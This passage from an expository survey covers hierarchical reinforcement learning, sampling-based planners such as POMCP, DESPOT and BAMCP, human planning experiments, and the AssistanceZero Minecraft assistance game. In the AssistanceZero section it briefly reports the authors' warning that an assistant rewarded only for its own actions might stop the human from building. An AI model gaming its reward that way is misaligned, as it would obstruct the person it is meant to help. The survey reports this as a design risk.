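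The result is the best plan only among those the hierarchy can express, which here are 256 out of a trillion. A plan that turns left after the third step isn't among them unless one of the routines turns left there. Adding the four single actions to the list of routines would restore every possible plan, but the search would then be at least as large as it was without the hierarchy.

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh called such routines options. An option consists of a policy, the states in which it can start, and a rule for when it stops. In the simplest version, the programmer supplies each option's policy and the agent learns only when to use which. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) requires less of the programmer, who specifies when each subtask ends and how desirable each way of ending is. The agent learns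 the policy for each subtask.

MAXQ also splits the value of a state into parts. In Dietterich's example, a taxi is one move away from a passenger. The rewards are −1 for that move, −1 for picking the passenger up, −7 for the drive, −1 for setting the passenger down, and +20 for the delivery, for a total of 10. MAXQ stores −1 for the move, 0 for completing the navigation subtask after it, −1 for completing the pick-up, and +12 for completing the rest of the job. The best route to a place doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the taxi, so the navigation subtask can ignore the passenger, and the agent can use it for both fetching and delivering.

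Long steps can also make a model more accurate. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* points out that a person may have a good idea of their chance of beating a particular chess opponent without being able to predict the moves.

### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

A policy is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest expected reward among the policies the hierarchy allows. Recursive optimality is weaker, requiring only that each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own measure, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

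Dietterich shows the difference with a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors to reach a goal in the next room. Each move has a reward of −1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. The programmer defines a subtask, "leave the room", in which both doors count as equally good. Suppose the robot starts 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower.

| Policy | Door | Moves to the door | Moves to the goal | Total |
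|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursively optimal | Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Hierarchically optimal | Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The loss disappears if the programmer gives the doors values of −2 and −6. But those values come from solving the next room, which the planner was supposed to do. An algorithm that Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin published in 1995 starts with guesses and corrects them until the policy is hierarchically optimal. Dietterich notes that the algorithm has to solve the hierarchical problem repeatedly, which isn't always faster than solving the original one. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes giving the subtask the robot's destination as another remedy. The robot then picks the right door, but what it learns for one destination may not carry over to another.

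MAXQ is designed to reach only recursive optimality because this lets the agent solve each subtask without knowing its context, and so reuse the solution. The programmer can still make serious mistakes in defining the subtasks. For example, suppose the robot can also move back to the first room, and the second room's subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A robot that starts near a door will then walk in and out forever.

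An agent can recover some of the loss while it acts. It can recompute the best choice at every step, instead of running each routine to its end, and switch if another routine now looks better. Dietterich found that this improved the policies in his experiments, although the agent has to learn the values of states within routines as well as at their ends. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims to prove which way of executing a hierarchical policy has the highest value.

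### When the saving is proved

In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) prove that a hierarchy can save computation. They divide the states of an MDP into blocks, such as the rooms of a building, which connect through exit states. The saving is large if there are few exits and the blocks are small or repeat often. Two blocks count as repeats only if their transition probabilities and rewards match.

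The planner solves each type of block separately for several exit profiles. An exit profile assigns a value to each exit, like the −2 and −6 above, and stands in for everything outside the block. The planner then chooses among the resulting routines by looking only at the exits. The number of operations is roughly

X · (K · M² · A + E²) · M

where X is the number of exit profiles for each type of block, K the number of types, M the number of states in the largest block, A the number of actions and E the total number of exit states. Without a hierarchy, the number is roughly S² · A · M, where S is the number of states. For a building with 10,000 states, four actions, 100 rooms of about 100 states each, 200 exit states and two exit profiles per type of room, the formulas give:

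| Planner | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| No hierarchy | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Hierarchy, 100 different rooms | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Hierarchy, 100 identical rooms | 1.6 × 10⁷ |

Dividing the building into rooms reduces the computation needed for planning by a factor of about 50, and the repetition reduces it by another factor of about 50. Repetition also speeds up learning. For posterior sampling, Wen and colleagues derive a regret bound in which M√K replaces the number of states, so the bound is about 100 times smaller when the rooms are identical.

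These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, because an MDP of this size was already tractable and the hierarchy only reduces the computation needed to solve it. When there are too many states to list, that reduction could make planning possible, but only if the numbers of block types and exits stay small.

How much value the agent loses depends on the exit profiles. If each block's routines are within Δ of the best whatever values the exits have, the whole plan is within Δ · E of optimal. When the agent can choose with certainty which exit it leaves by, one profile per exit is enough and the agent loses no value. Dietterich's robot can choose its exit this way. Replacing "leave the room" with "leave by the upper door" and "leave by the lower door" lets the planner compare totals of 6 and 8 and pick the right door.

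If chance affects which exit the agent reaches, the planner needs a fine grid of profiles. A spacing of ε allows a loss of up to 2ε per exit state. If the total reward in the building with 200 exit states is at most 100, limiting the loss to 1 requires ε = 0.0025 and up to 40,000 values for each exit. A room with two exits then needs up to 1.6 billion profiles, and a room with three needs up to 64 trillion. Wen and colleagues call the method efficient when no block has more than about three exits, but that can hold only if the guarantee is much looser than this one. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* likewise objects that the number of subtasks needed to guarantee optimality grows exponentially and becomes impractical.

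Wen and colleagues also assume that the agent starts with the right division into blocks and knows which blocks match. Most work on the benefits of hierarchy similarly takes the routines as given, according to *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (2024), which studies agents that have to learn the routines. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) claims the first upper bound on the amount of experience an agent needs to learn the policies of a hierarchy in parallel. It points out that the algorithm behind Wen and colleagues' regret bound never learns a hierarchical policy.

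*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs tasks on which knowing the hierarchy exponentially reduces the amount of learning needed. It also gives examples of tasks that are compatible with a hierarchy, but on which an agent that uses the hierarchy loses reward in proportion to the horizon. On such tasks the agent can lose a fixed share of the achievable reward, however long it plans.

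### Estimating many people's values together

Hierarchical statistical models are useful when data are scarce. Suppose an agent wants to estimate how much a person values quiet on a numerical scale. The person gives four reports that average 8, and each report contains random noise with a variance of 4, so the average has a variance of 4/4 = 1. Across the population, this value has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. If both the noise and the population values are normally distributed, the equal variances give the person's average and the population mean equal weight, so the estimate is 6.

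With n reports, the weight on the person's own average is n/(n + 4).

| Reports (averaging 8) | Weight on the person's average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 7.6 |

With four reports, pooling halves the expected squared error, from 1 to 0.5, if the assumptions about the population are right. Usually the agent must also estimate the population's mean and variance from everyone's reports. The hypotheses about different people then share parameters, so evidence about one person changes the estimates for the others.

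This also keeps the inference manageable. If an agent serves 1,000 people and considers ten value hypotheses for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. But in a hierarchical model, people's values are independent of each other once the population's parameters are fixed, so for each setting of those parameters the agent needs only 10,000 probabilities, ten per person.

Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that, for three or more normally distributed averages with equal and known variances, an estimate that shrinks them has a lower total expected squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. Because the guarantee covers only the total, the estimates for a minority of the averages can have much larger errors than they would without shrinkage.

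Suppose 99 people in 100 value quiet at 0 and one values it at 10. The population mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99. After four reports, a normal model with these parameters again gives about half the weight to each person's own reports, so its estimate for the person who values quiet at 10 is about 5.

| Expected squared error | Separate averages | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 99 | 1 | 0.25 |
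| The one who values quiet | 1 | 25 |
| Total for all 100 | 100 | 50 |

Pooling halves the total error but makes the error for the one person 25 times larger. If providing quiet would cost 6, an agent that uses the pooled estimate will refuse, even though the person values it at 10. If the person had made no reports, the agent would have assumed a value of 0.1.

Most of the damage comes from assuming a single bell curve. A model with two groups would almost certainly put this person in the right group, because their average of 10 is ten standard deviations from the majority's value. But someone has to include the smaller group as a hypothesis, and the model still needs clear evidence to assign anyone to it. A single report of 6 is about 12 times more probable from a member of the minority than from a member of the majority. Since the majority is 99 times as large, the model would give only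 an 11% probability that the person belongs to the minority.

### Pruning and reuse in human planning

People face the same growth in the number of plans, and psychologists have measured some of the shortcuts they use. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a task with six states. Each state had two moves, which led to fixed destinations and each brought a gain or loss. The volunteers planned up to eight moves ahead, choosing among up to 256 sequences. Some of the best sequences passed through a large loss on the way to a larger gain.

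The volunteers often stopped evaluating a sequence when it reached a large loss, which Huys and colleagues call pruning. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end matched 77% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model matched 91%. It included pruning, a general reluctance to look far ahead, and an attraction to states that had led to rewards before. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

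Three groups faced large losses of different sizes. For the group with losses of 140, pruning didn't worsen the outcome, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. For the group with losses of 70, pruning made the outcome much worse, yet the model comparison showed no difference between the groups in the tendency to prune. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex that people don't adjust to its consequences. The volunteers did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this didn't explain the pruning.

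*Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) used a later version of the task and found that people also break a problem into subgoals and reuse sequences that worked before. Each person came to favour certain sequences, which then functioned like options. Participants chose subgoals that reduced the computation needed for planning by nearly as much as possible, but they still pruned even when it hurt them.

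Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, work through one five-move problem from this experiment. The best sequence earns 70 points, from two gains of 140 and three losses of 70. Participants most often chose the second best of the 32 sequences, which earns 60 points, a seventh less than the best, but takes much less computation to find.

Other shortcuts could be more dangerous outside a laboratory. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* reports that people planning a three-step spaceship journey tended to ignore unlikely outcomes, which had probabilities of 5% or 25%. Ignoring them is sensible if outcomes have similar stakes. But in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million loss of 10 million, someone who planned this way would consider only the usual gain of 1 and ignore the possible loss.

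### Choosing subgoals by their cost

A good subgoal reduces searching without making the route much longer. On an open grid, 221 squares lie within 10 moves of the start, but only 61 lie within 5. A search that spreads out in every direction may examine all 221 to find a goal 10 moves away. With a subgoal at the midpoint, two searches of 5 moves each examine at most 122.

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a theory of which subgoals people choose. It scores a set of subgoals by the length of the resulting routes plus the running time of the search, averaged over the journeys a person might have to make. As in bounded optimality, the objective includes the computation the agent uses. The best subgoals therefore depend on the search method. A subgoal hinders an agent that wanders at random, because the agent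 would often have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

The experiment tested the theory on 30 networks of eight locations. Of the 952 people who completed it, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included in the analysis. Each person made a series of journeys through one network, then named a location they would use as a subgoal for each of ten journeys. The answers fitted the theory better than two rival theories of what subgoals are for, but the best fit was a simple rule of choosing locations that lie on many shortest paths. In the analysis of all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight locations, this rule closely matched the theory's predictions for one of the search methods.

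Subgoals were only modestly linked to actual performance. People who named subgoals more often took shorter paths (a correlation of −0.29, or about 8% of the variation), but Correa and colleagues detected no link with how long they took. When a journey had several equally short routes, people had taken one that passed through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, against 70.5% expected by chance. Since subgoals weren't assigned at random, better navigators may have been more likely to name them. The study also excluded anyone whose routes were on average more than 75% longer than necessary, so it provides little evidence about poor planners.

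People may be able to find such subgoals without calculating how much computation planning takes. Correa and colleagues note that finding the best division of a task by brute force takes more computation than solving the task, and suggest that people could instead remember which locations they pass through often. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks develop human-like preferences for subgoals as they learn to navigate networks of locations.

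### Planning depth and expertise

Small tasks limit how far anyone can plan. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by using a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The board allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions (*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*). The 2023 study found that players looked further ahead as they became more skilled.

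*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* estimates the depth by fitting a model of tree search to people's moves. For people with hours of practice, the estimate is about five moves, with an average of 636 search steps per decision. There are about 45 million sequences of five moves from an empty board, so the model can reach that depth only by ignoring nearly all of them. Choosing which moves to examine may therefore matter as much as depth. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from searching ahead or from recognising patterns.

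People also adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants solved problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead, and the model with the minimum necessary depth usually fitted their first plans best.

### What the laboratory tasks leave out

In a university press release carried by Medical Xpress (2023), Wei Ji Ma, one of van Opheusden's co-authors, said that even modest practice can deepen planning, but researchers still have to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life. Most of the tasks described here are small enough for a computer to solve exactly, so researchers can measure how much worse a shortcut does than the best policy. They can't do this when the best policy is unknown.

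The tasks may also make subgoals unusually easy to find. Daniel and colleagues point out that the gain of 140 gave participants an obvious place to end each routine, and that it is unclear whether people would divide the problem equally well without it. Participants could practise and try again after a mistake, which people often can't do with a career or a medical treatment. The experimenters also fixed the points or the goal in advance, so the results don't show how people plan while they are still working out what they want.

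## Simulation experiments with sampling planners

Researchers have also tested planners on problems far too large to solve exactly. They run several planners many times on the same simulated task and compare the average scores. This usually shows which planner does best on that task, but not how much better an ideal planner would do.

### Pac-Man with hidden ghosts

When Silver and Veness introduced POMCP in 2010, they tested it on Battleship, which has about 10¹⁸ states, and on Pocman, a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶. In Pocman, the player moves through a 17 × 19 maze, eating food and avoiding four ghosts, but can only see ghosts along straight lines, hear them within two squares and smell food in neighbouring squares. The player loses 1 point per move, gains 10 for each piece of food, and loses 100 if caught, which ends the game.

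Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, ran POMCP on Pocman with one second of planning per move. Under their simple default policy, the player runs from any ghost it detects, or chases the ghost after eating a power pill, and otherwise wanders without doubling back. This policy scored 81 on average when used alone. POMCP scored 294 with it, so the search added more than 200 points.

Ye and colleagues introduced their own planner, also called DESPOT. Like PEGASUS, it draws its random numbers in advance. It samples a set of scenarios from the current belief and builds a tree that includes every action, but only the observations that occur in those scenarios. With Pocman's 4 actions and 1,024 observations, a complete tree has about 10¹⁸ nodes at a depth of five moves. With 100 scenarios, DESPOT's tree has at most 4⁵ × 100 = 102,400 nodes at that depth. Even this tree grows exponentially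 with depth, so DESPOT builds only the parts that look promising and stops when its time runs out.

The experiment also included SARSOP, which computes a policy in advance. POMCP and DESPOT had one second per step. In Rock Sample, a rover has to find out which rocks are good, using a sensor that is less reliable at a distance. Laser Tag is a version of Tag in which the robot has to work out its own position from noisy distance readings.

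| Problem | States | Possible observations | POMCP | DESPOT | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | 30 | −7.14 | −6.23 | −6.03 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | about 1.5 million | −19.58 | −8.45 | Too large |
| Rock Sample, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 3 | 16.80 | 20.93 | 21.47 |
| Rock Sample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 3 | 18.10 | 21.75 | 21.56 |
| Rock Sample, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 3 | 12.23 | 18.64 | Too large |
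| Pocman | about 10⁵⁶ | 1,024 | 294 | 318 | Too large |
| Bridge Crossing | 10 | 1 | −20.00 | −7.40 | −7.40 |

DESPOT's lead over POMCP depends partly on how the experiments were set up. Silver and Veness had reported higher scores for POMCP on Rock Sample, 20.71 with 8 rocks and 15.32 with 15. Against those scores, DESPOT's lead almost disappears on the smallest version and falls by about half on the largest. In Laser Tag, Ye and colleagues gave POMCP a weaker default policy than DESPOT, because POMCP can't use rules that depend on the robot's most likely position.

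POMCP did worst on Bridge Crossing, the smallest problem. A person has to cross a dark bridge with ten positions and starts at one end, unsure of the exact spot. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and calling for rescue carries a penalty of 20 plus the distance already covered. The best policy is to keep walking, but each step forward raises the penalty for rescue, so calling for rescue at once looks best until a simulation reaches the far side. POMCP called for rescue at once every time. Ye and colleagues designed the problem to show the weakness of UCT that Coquelin and Munos had described. A computer could have tried all 88,572 sequences of up to ten actions, so the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a sampling planner.

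Problems with many possible actions remain difficult. *Bayesian Optimized Monte Carlo Planning* (2020) explains that large numbers of actions and observations leave planners like POMCP with shallow trees and poor estimates, and presents a planner that handles many actions better. POMCP is still widely used, according to *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026). Outside simulations, Ye and colleagues used DESPOT to drive a golf cart among pedestrians, and DESPOT was a core part of the mine-detection strategy that won a robotics competition in 2015.

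### Too few scenarios

DESPOT searches for the policy that does best in its sampled scenarios, so it can choose one that did well in them only by chance. This problem, called the optimizer's curse, gets worse when there are many possible observations.

Ye and colleagues demonstrate this with an adventurer in a row of five cells, the last of which holds a treasure. Every move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, which carries a penalty of 10 and ends the trip. The treasure is worth between 101 and 150, and a sensor reports its value correctly 70% of the time. The best policy is to stay put, because the adventurer would have to survive four moves in a row to reach the treasure.

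With 500 scenarios and only two possible treasure values, DESPOT always stayed put. With 50 possible values, the scenarios split into 50 branches after the first step, leaving a handful in each. In some branches, few or none of the scenarios included a wreck. About half of the trees Ye and colleagues built then recommended moving, and the average score was −6.06.

DESPOT corrects for this by subtracting a penalty for each decision point in a policy, so a large policy has to do much better in the sample to be chosen over the default rule. The penalty raised the adventurer's score to 0, the best possible. In Pocman it raised the score from 270 to 318, but it made little difference on problems with few observations.

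The default policy can matter even more. DESPOT's score in Pocman was below zero with a default policy of always moving north, and as high as 285 with random moves. So part of the score comes from knowledge the programmers built in, even though the search improved every default policy they tried.

### How far from the best?

In Pocman, an average score of 318 is better than 294, but nobody knows the highest average any policy could achieve. Any policy's true average is a lower bound on that maximum. An upper bound is harder to find because it has to hold for every policy, including those nobody has tried.

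Imagining that the agent has information it lacks gives an upper bound on the value of any policy. In the earlier example with two value hypotheses, an agent that knew the true hypothesis would act under the first and refrain under the second, for an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7. No policy can do better than that. Asking first is worth 6, so it is at most 1 below the best policy. It is actually the best policy, but the bound alone doesn't prove this.

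DESPOT starts its search from bounds of this kind. It can compute the upper bound by solving each scenario separately, as if the agent knew all the random numbers in advance, or by solving the MDP in which the agent sees the state. In either case it averages the results over the scenarios. The average limits the value any policy could achieve in the sample, though only approximately if DESPOT uses the MDP. As the search proceeds, the upper bound usually falls and the lower bound rises. DESPOT stops when the gap between them is small enough or time runs out.

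Such a bound can be very loose when the problem is hard because information is missing. Suppose the two value hypotheses are equally likely and the agent can't ask. Refraining is then the best choice and is worth 0. An agent that knew the answer would average 5, so the bound is 5 too high. A cruder bound assumes that the agent earns the largest possible reward at every step. In Tag, with a discount factor of 0.95, this gives 10/0.05 = 200, while the best planner scored about −6. DESPOT still scored −6.29 with this bound and a good default policy. A bound can therefore be good enough to guide a search without showing how close the result is to optimal.

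DESPOT's final gap limits only how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best penalised policy in the sampled tree. Ye and colleagues prove this limit on the assumption that the starting upper bounds are correct. If they are too low by up to δ, the possible loss grows by δ. In Pocman, the starting bound was a hand-made estimate that may not be a true upper bound.

A second theorem shows that planning on the sampled tree with a modest number of scenarios is enough to do well on the real problem if some small policy is nearly optimal. This guarantee is weak at the sample sizes used in the experiments. For Tag, with 500 scenarios and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees nothing once the small policy has ten decision points. The evidence that DESPOT works well on Tag is its score, which is close to SARSOP's.

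### Planning while learning the model

POMCP and DESPOT plan with a known model of how the simulated world works. Bayes-adaptive planning is for an agent that sees the current state but has to learn how its actions change that state. The agent's belief about the rules becomes part of the state used for planning, so the agent can plan actions that help it learn the rules.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced BAMCP, which applies tree search to this problem. BAMCP draws one complete model of the world at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. This avoids updating the belief by Bayes' rule at every node of the tree, which would take too long for all but the simplest priors.

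The planner does not need to apply Bayes' rule during the simulations, because the simulations that reach a given observation already contain the models in the right proportions. Suppose a switch opens a door with probability 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under another, and the agent considers the models equally likely. Of 1,000 simulations that press the switch, about 450 open the door under the first model and 50 under the second. So 90% of the simulations that continue from "the door opened" use the first model, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives. Guez and colleagues prove that the proportions match Bayes' rule at every node. They also have BAMCP sample only the parts of a model that a simulation needs, which made it 35 times faster in a maze.

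| Task | States | Planning time per step | BAMCP | Best rival with the same time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop | 9 | 0.25 seconds | 387.6 | 386.0 |
| Small grid | 25 | 1 second | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| Large grid | 100 | 1 second | 32.7 | 21.8 |
| Maze with flags | 264 | 1.5 seconds | 965 | 671 |

BAMCP came first on all four tasks without special tuning, while its rivals needed different settings for each. An older method had scored 818 in the maze, but without a reported time limit. On the double loop, Strens's original version of posterior sampling had scored 377, also with no reported timing. Although posterior sampling never plans in order to learn, on this task it scored less than 3% below BAMCP.

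Guez and colleagues also tested BAMCP on bandit problems with independent arms, for which a method developed by John Gittins gives the best choice exactly. In one test, a safe arm always gave a reward of 0.5, and a risky arm gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. BAMCP's choices approached the correct ones as the number of simulations grew, but slowly when the arms were nearly equal in value. In one such case, the risky arm's expected reward was 0.47 given the evidence so far. Trying it was still the better choice, because the agent might learn that its average reward was above 0.5. The two choices had values of about 10.088 and 10.084, so the wrong one would have been only slightly worse.

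The largest test used an infinite grid in which each row and column had its own hidden tendency to contain rewards. The agent had to infer these tendencies from the squares it had visited. Its score rose with more planning time, and fell when Guez and colleagues gave it a prior with the rows and columns swapped. More planning time doesn't correct a wrong prior, at least in the 200 steps they measured.

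According to *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), the posterior in this kind of work usually covers how the world changes, not what is rewarding, so the results are only indirect evidence about uncertainty over values. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the approach to agents that learn from stored data.

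### A sampled version of AIXI

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that replaces both of AIXI's impossible calculations. It uses a version of UCT instead of summing over all futures. It averages over prediction suffix trees, models that predict the next observation from a limited stretch of recent history, instead of over every computer program. Like AIXI, it gives simpler models more weight.

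An algorithm called context-tree weighting quickly computes the exact average over these trees. The time to process a new observation grows in proportion to the length of history the trees use, but does not depend on how long the agent has been running, so the agent can run for millions of steps without slowing down.

The agent gives up much of AIXI's generality in return. If its trees look back only fifty steps, it can't represent the effect of something that happened a thousand steps ago unless some trace of the event remains in recent history. The paper argues, without a completely rigorous proof, that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible over a long enough life. The argument assumes that a limited stretch of recent history determines the odds of what comes next, that the rules never change, and that the agent can recover from every mistake.

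A perfect Bayesian planner would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile. MC-AIXI-CTW plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so its plans give no weight to information that would become useful only after that. To compensate, it takes some exploratory actions regardless of the plan. This is reasonable if every mistake is reversible, but could be disastrous otherwise.

The tests included noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, a partially observed Pac-Man and several small POMDPs. In one of these, Tiger, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. The reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the wrong one and −1 for listening, which gives the correct answer 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door indicated as safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. A computer can easily find the best policy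 for Tiger from a full description, but MC-AIXI-CTW didn't have one and had to learn from experience that listening was informative. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the work, presents MC-AIXI-CTW as the first practical agent built from the theory of AIXI.

### An assistant that has to guess the goal

In a more recent experiment, the uncertainty was about what another person wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A human has the plan of a house, and an assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. They can watch each other's actions but have no other way to communicate.

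The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. On each turn, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, and the human and the assistant share the score. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier experiments on assistance games had fewer than 20.

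Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing a model of the human's behaviour. Finding the best assistant for that model is then an ordinary POMDP with a hidden goal. They first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without planning ahead, but it barely helped. Early in training, almost every block the assistant places is wrong, so it learns to do nothing. The shared score also depends on the human's actions, which makes it hard to work out whether the assistant's own actions were good.

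Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the value of positions, and tree search to choose among the moves. The search requires knowing the result of each move. In the building game, the result depends on what the human does next and on what the human wants, so AssistanceZero's network has two more outputs. One predicts the human's next action. The other gives, for each position in the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.

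Each simulation in the search works as follows:

1. The program picks an action for the assistant. It favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations, that the network suggests, or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws an action for the human from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goal. For example, if a position has a 70% chance of being wood in the finished house and a 30% chance of being empty, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
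4. It adds both actions to the history and gives the longer history to the network, which revises its predictions.
5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't examined before. It then takes the network's estimate of the remaining value and updates the averages along the path.

The fourth step lets the assistant plan for what it will learn. If the simulated human starts a second wall, the predicted house changes, and the rest of the simulation uses the new prediction.

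The network stores 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, one for each type of block (or empty space) at each position, rather than listing the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. These probabilities don't record connections between blocks, such as whether all the walls are made of the same material. The expected reward of a single action doesn't depend on those connections, because the score adds up block by block. Separate probabilities wouldn't be enough in a task where the value of one part depended on another.

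The simulator contains the true goal during training, so the network can learn by comparing its predictions with the actual house and the human's actual actions, which is a form of amortised inference. The network also learns to suggest the actions that the search selected. Because it tended to overfit to the houses it had just seen, an extra term in the training loss discourages it from changing its predictions too quickly. Removing that term reduced the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%, and removing its memory of earlier steps made the assistant useless.

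### Results with a simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with a simulated human in 1,000 episodes, using houses that hadn't appeared in training. In the table, a human action means placing or breaking a block.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | None |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
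| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human completed more of the house with 21% fewer actions. The best version of PPO achieved its 7.2% only after Laidlaw and colleagues changed its reward to count just the assistant's own actions. They warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might get more of it by stopping the human from building.

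Turning off the search during the test made no measurable difference, probably because the network had already learned to imitate the search's choices during training, when the search ran 100 simulations per decision. But the search in the test used only 20 simulations, about as many as the available graphics card could run in real time, so a much longer search might still have helped.

Even when Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO to predict the house as an extra task, it never did more than 3% of the building. This suggests that planning with the predictions was important, although PPO and the planner differ in other ways too.

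### The model of the human

An assistant trained with a bad model of people may misread real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. Two models learned to build as efficiently as possible, but they finished far faster than real people and predicted people's actions very poorly. Three models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The last three combined imitation with tree search and came closest to people overall. After ten minutes, real people had completed 80% of the house, the imitation model that predicted best had completed 41%, and the same model with search had completed 75%.

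The assistants trained with the two efficient builders did worst when paired with the other models. For the remaining tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used an assistant trained with one of the combined models. They compared it with one trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers fine-tune language models on examples of good answers. The simulated human needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero.

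This comparison favours AssistanceZero in two ways. AssistanceZero was tested with the same simulated human it had trained with, and the imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, although it had first trained on 10,000 simulated episodes of building. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback because they saw no natural way to judge single actions, such as a step to the left.

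### The study with real participants

Sixteen people then built houses in Minecraft. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan. Participants weren't told anything about the assistants.

| Helper | Average helpfulness rating (out of 5) | 90% confidence interval |
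|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built a wall too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it often removed the others. This behaviour follows from treating the human's actions as evidence about the goal, and nobody programmed it in.

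This is better evidence than the simulations because real people could have behaved in ways the model didn't predict. But with 16 participants and one human expert, it gives only a rough estimate of the benefit.

### Limits of the building game

The problem was easier than the figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals suggests, because the houses came from a dataset that people had built in Minecraft and share features such as floors, walls and roofs. The assistant can therefore infer something about the rest of the house from watching the human build one wall, which would be impossible if every block were independent of the others. It can also do useful work, such as digging a foundation, before it knows much about the goal. The hardness proofs cover every possible pattern of goals, so success with one helpful pattern doesn't conflict with them.

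Laidlaw and colleagues had to shrink some of the houses to fit the small grid, and both players had unlimited blocks. The participants worked from a fixed plan, so the experiment tested whether an assistant can infer a goal that someone already has, not whether it can help a person who is still deciding what they want.

Fixing the human model also leaves out part of the original game. In an ideal partnership, the human would choose actions partly to inform the assistant, for instance by placing one block of each wall first. The simulated humans that used tree search planned as if their partner would do nothing, so the assistant never trained with a partner that planned for its help.

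Nobody knows how few actions a person would need with the best possible assistant. A house can't be more than 100% complete, but we can't infer from that limit how much effort an assistant could save. The experienced human's higher rating suggests there is room for improvement, although that player was probably not optimal either. Researchers could train an assistant that sees the plan and measure how much better it does. The best policy that sees the plan would give an upper bound, but the grid is too large to compute that policy exactly. A trained assistant might fall short of it, so its score would only estimate the bound.

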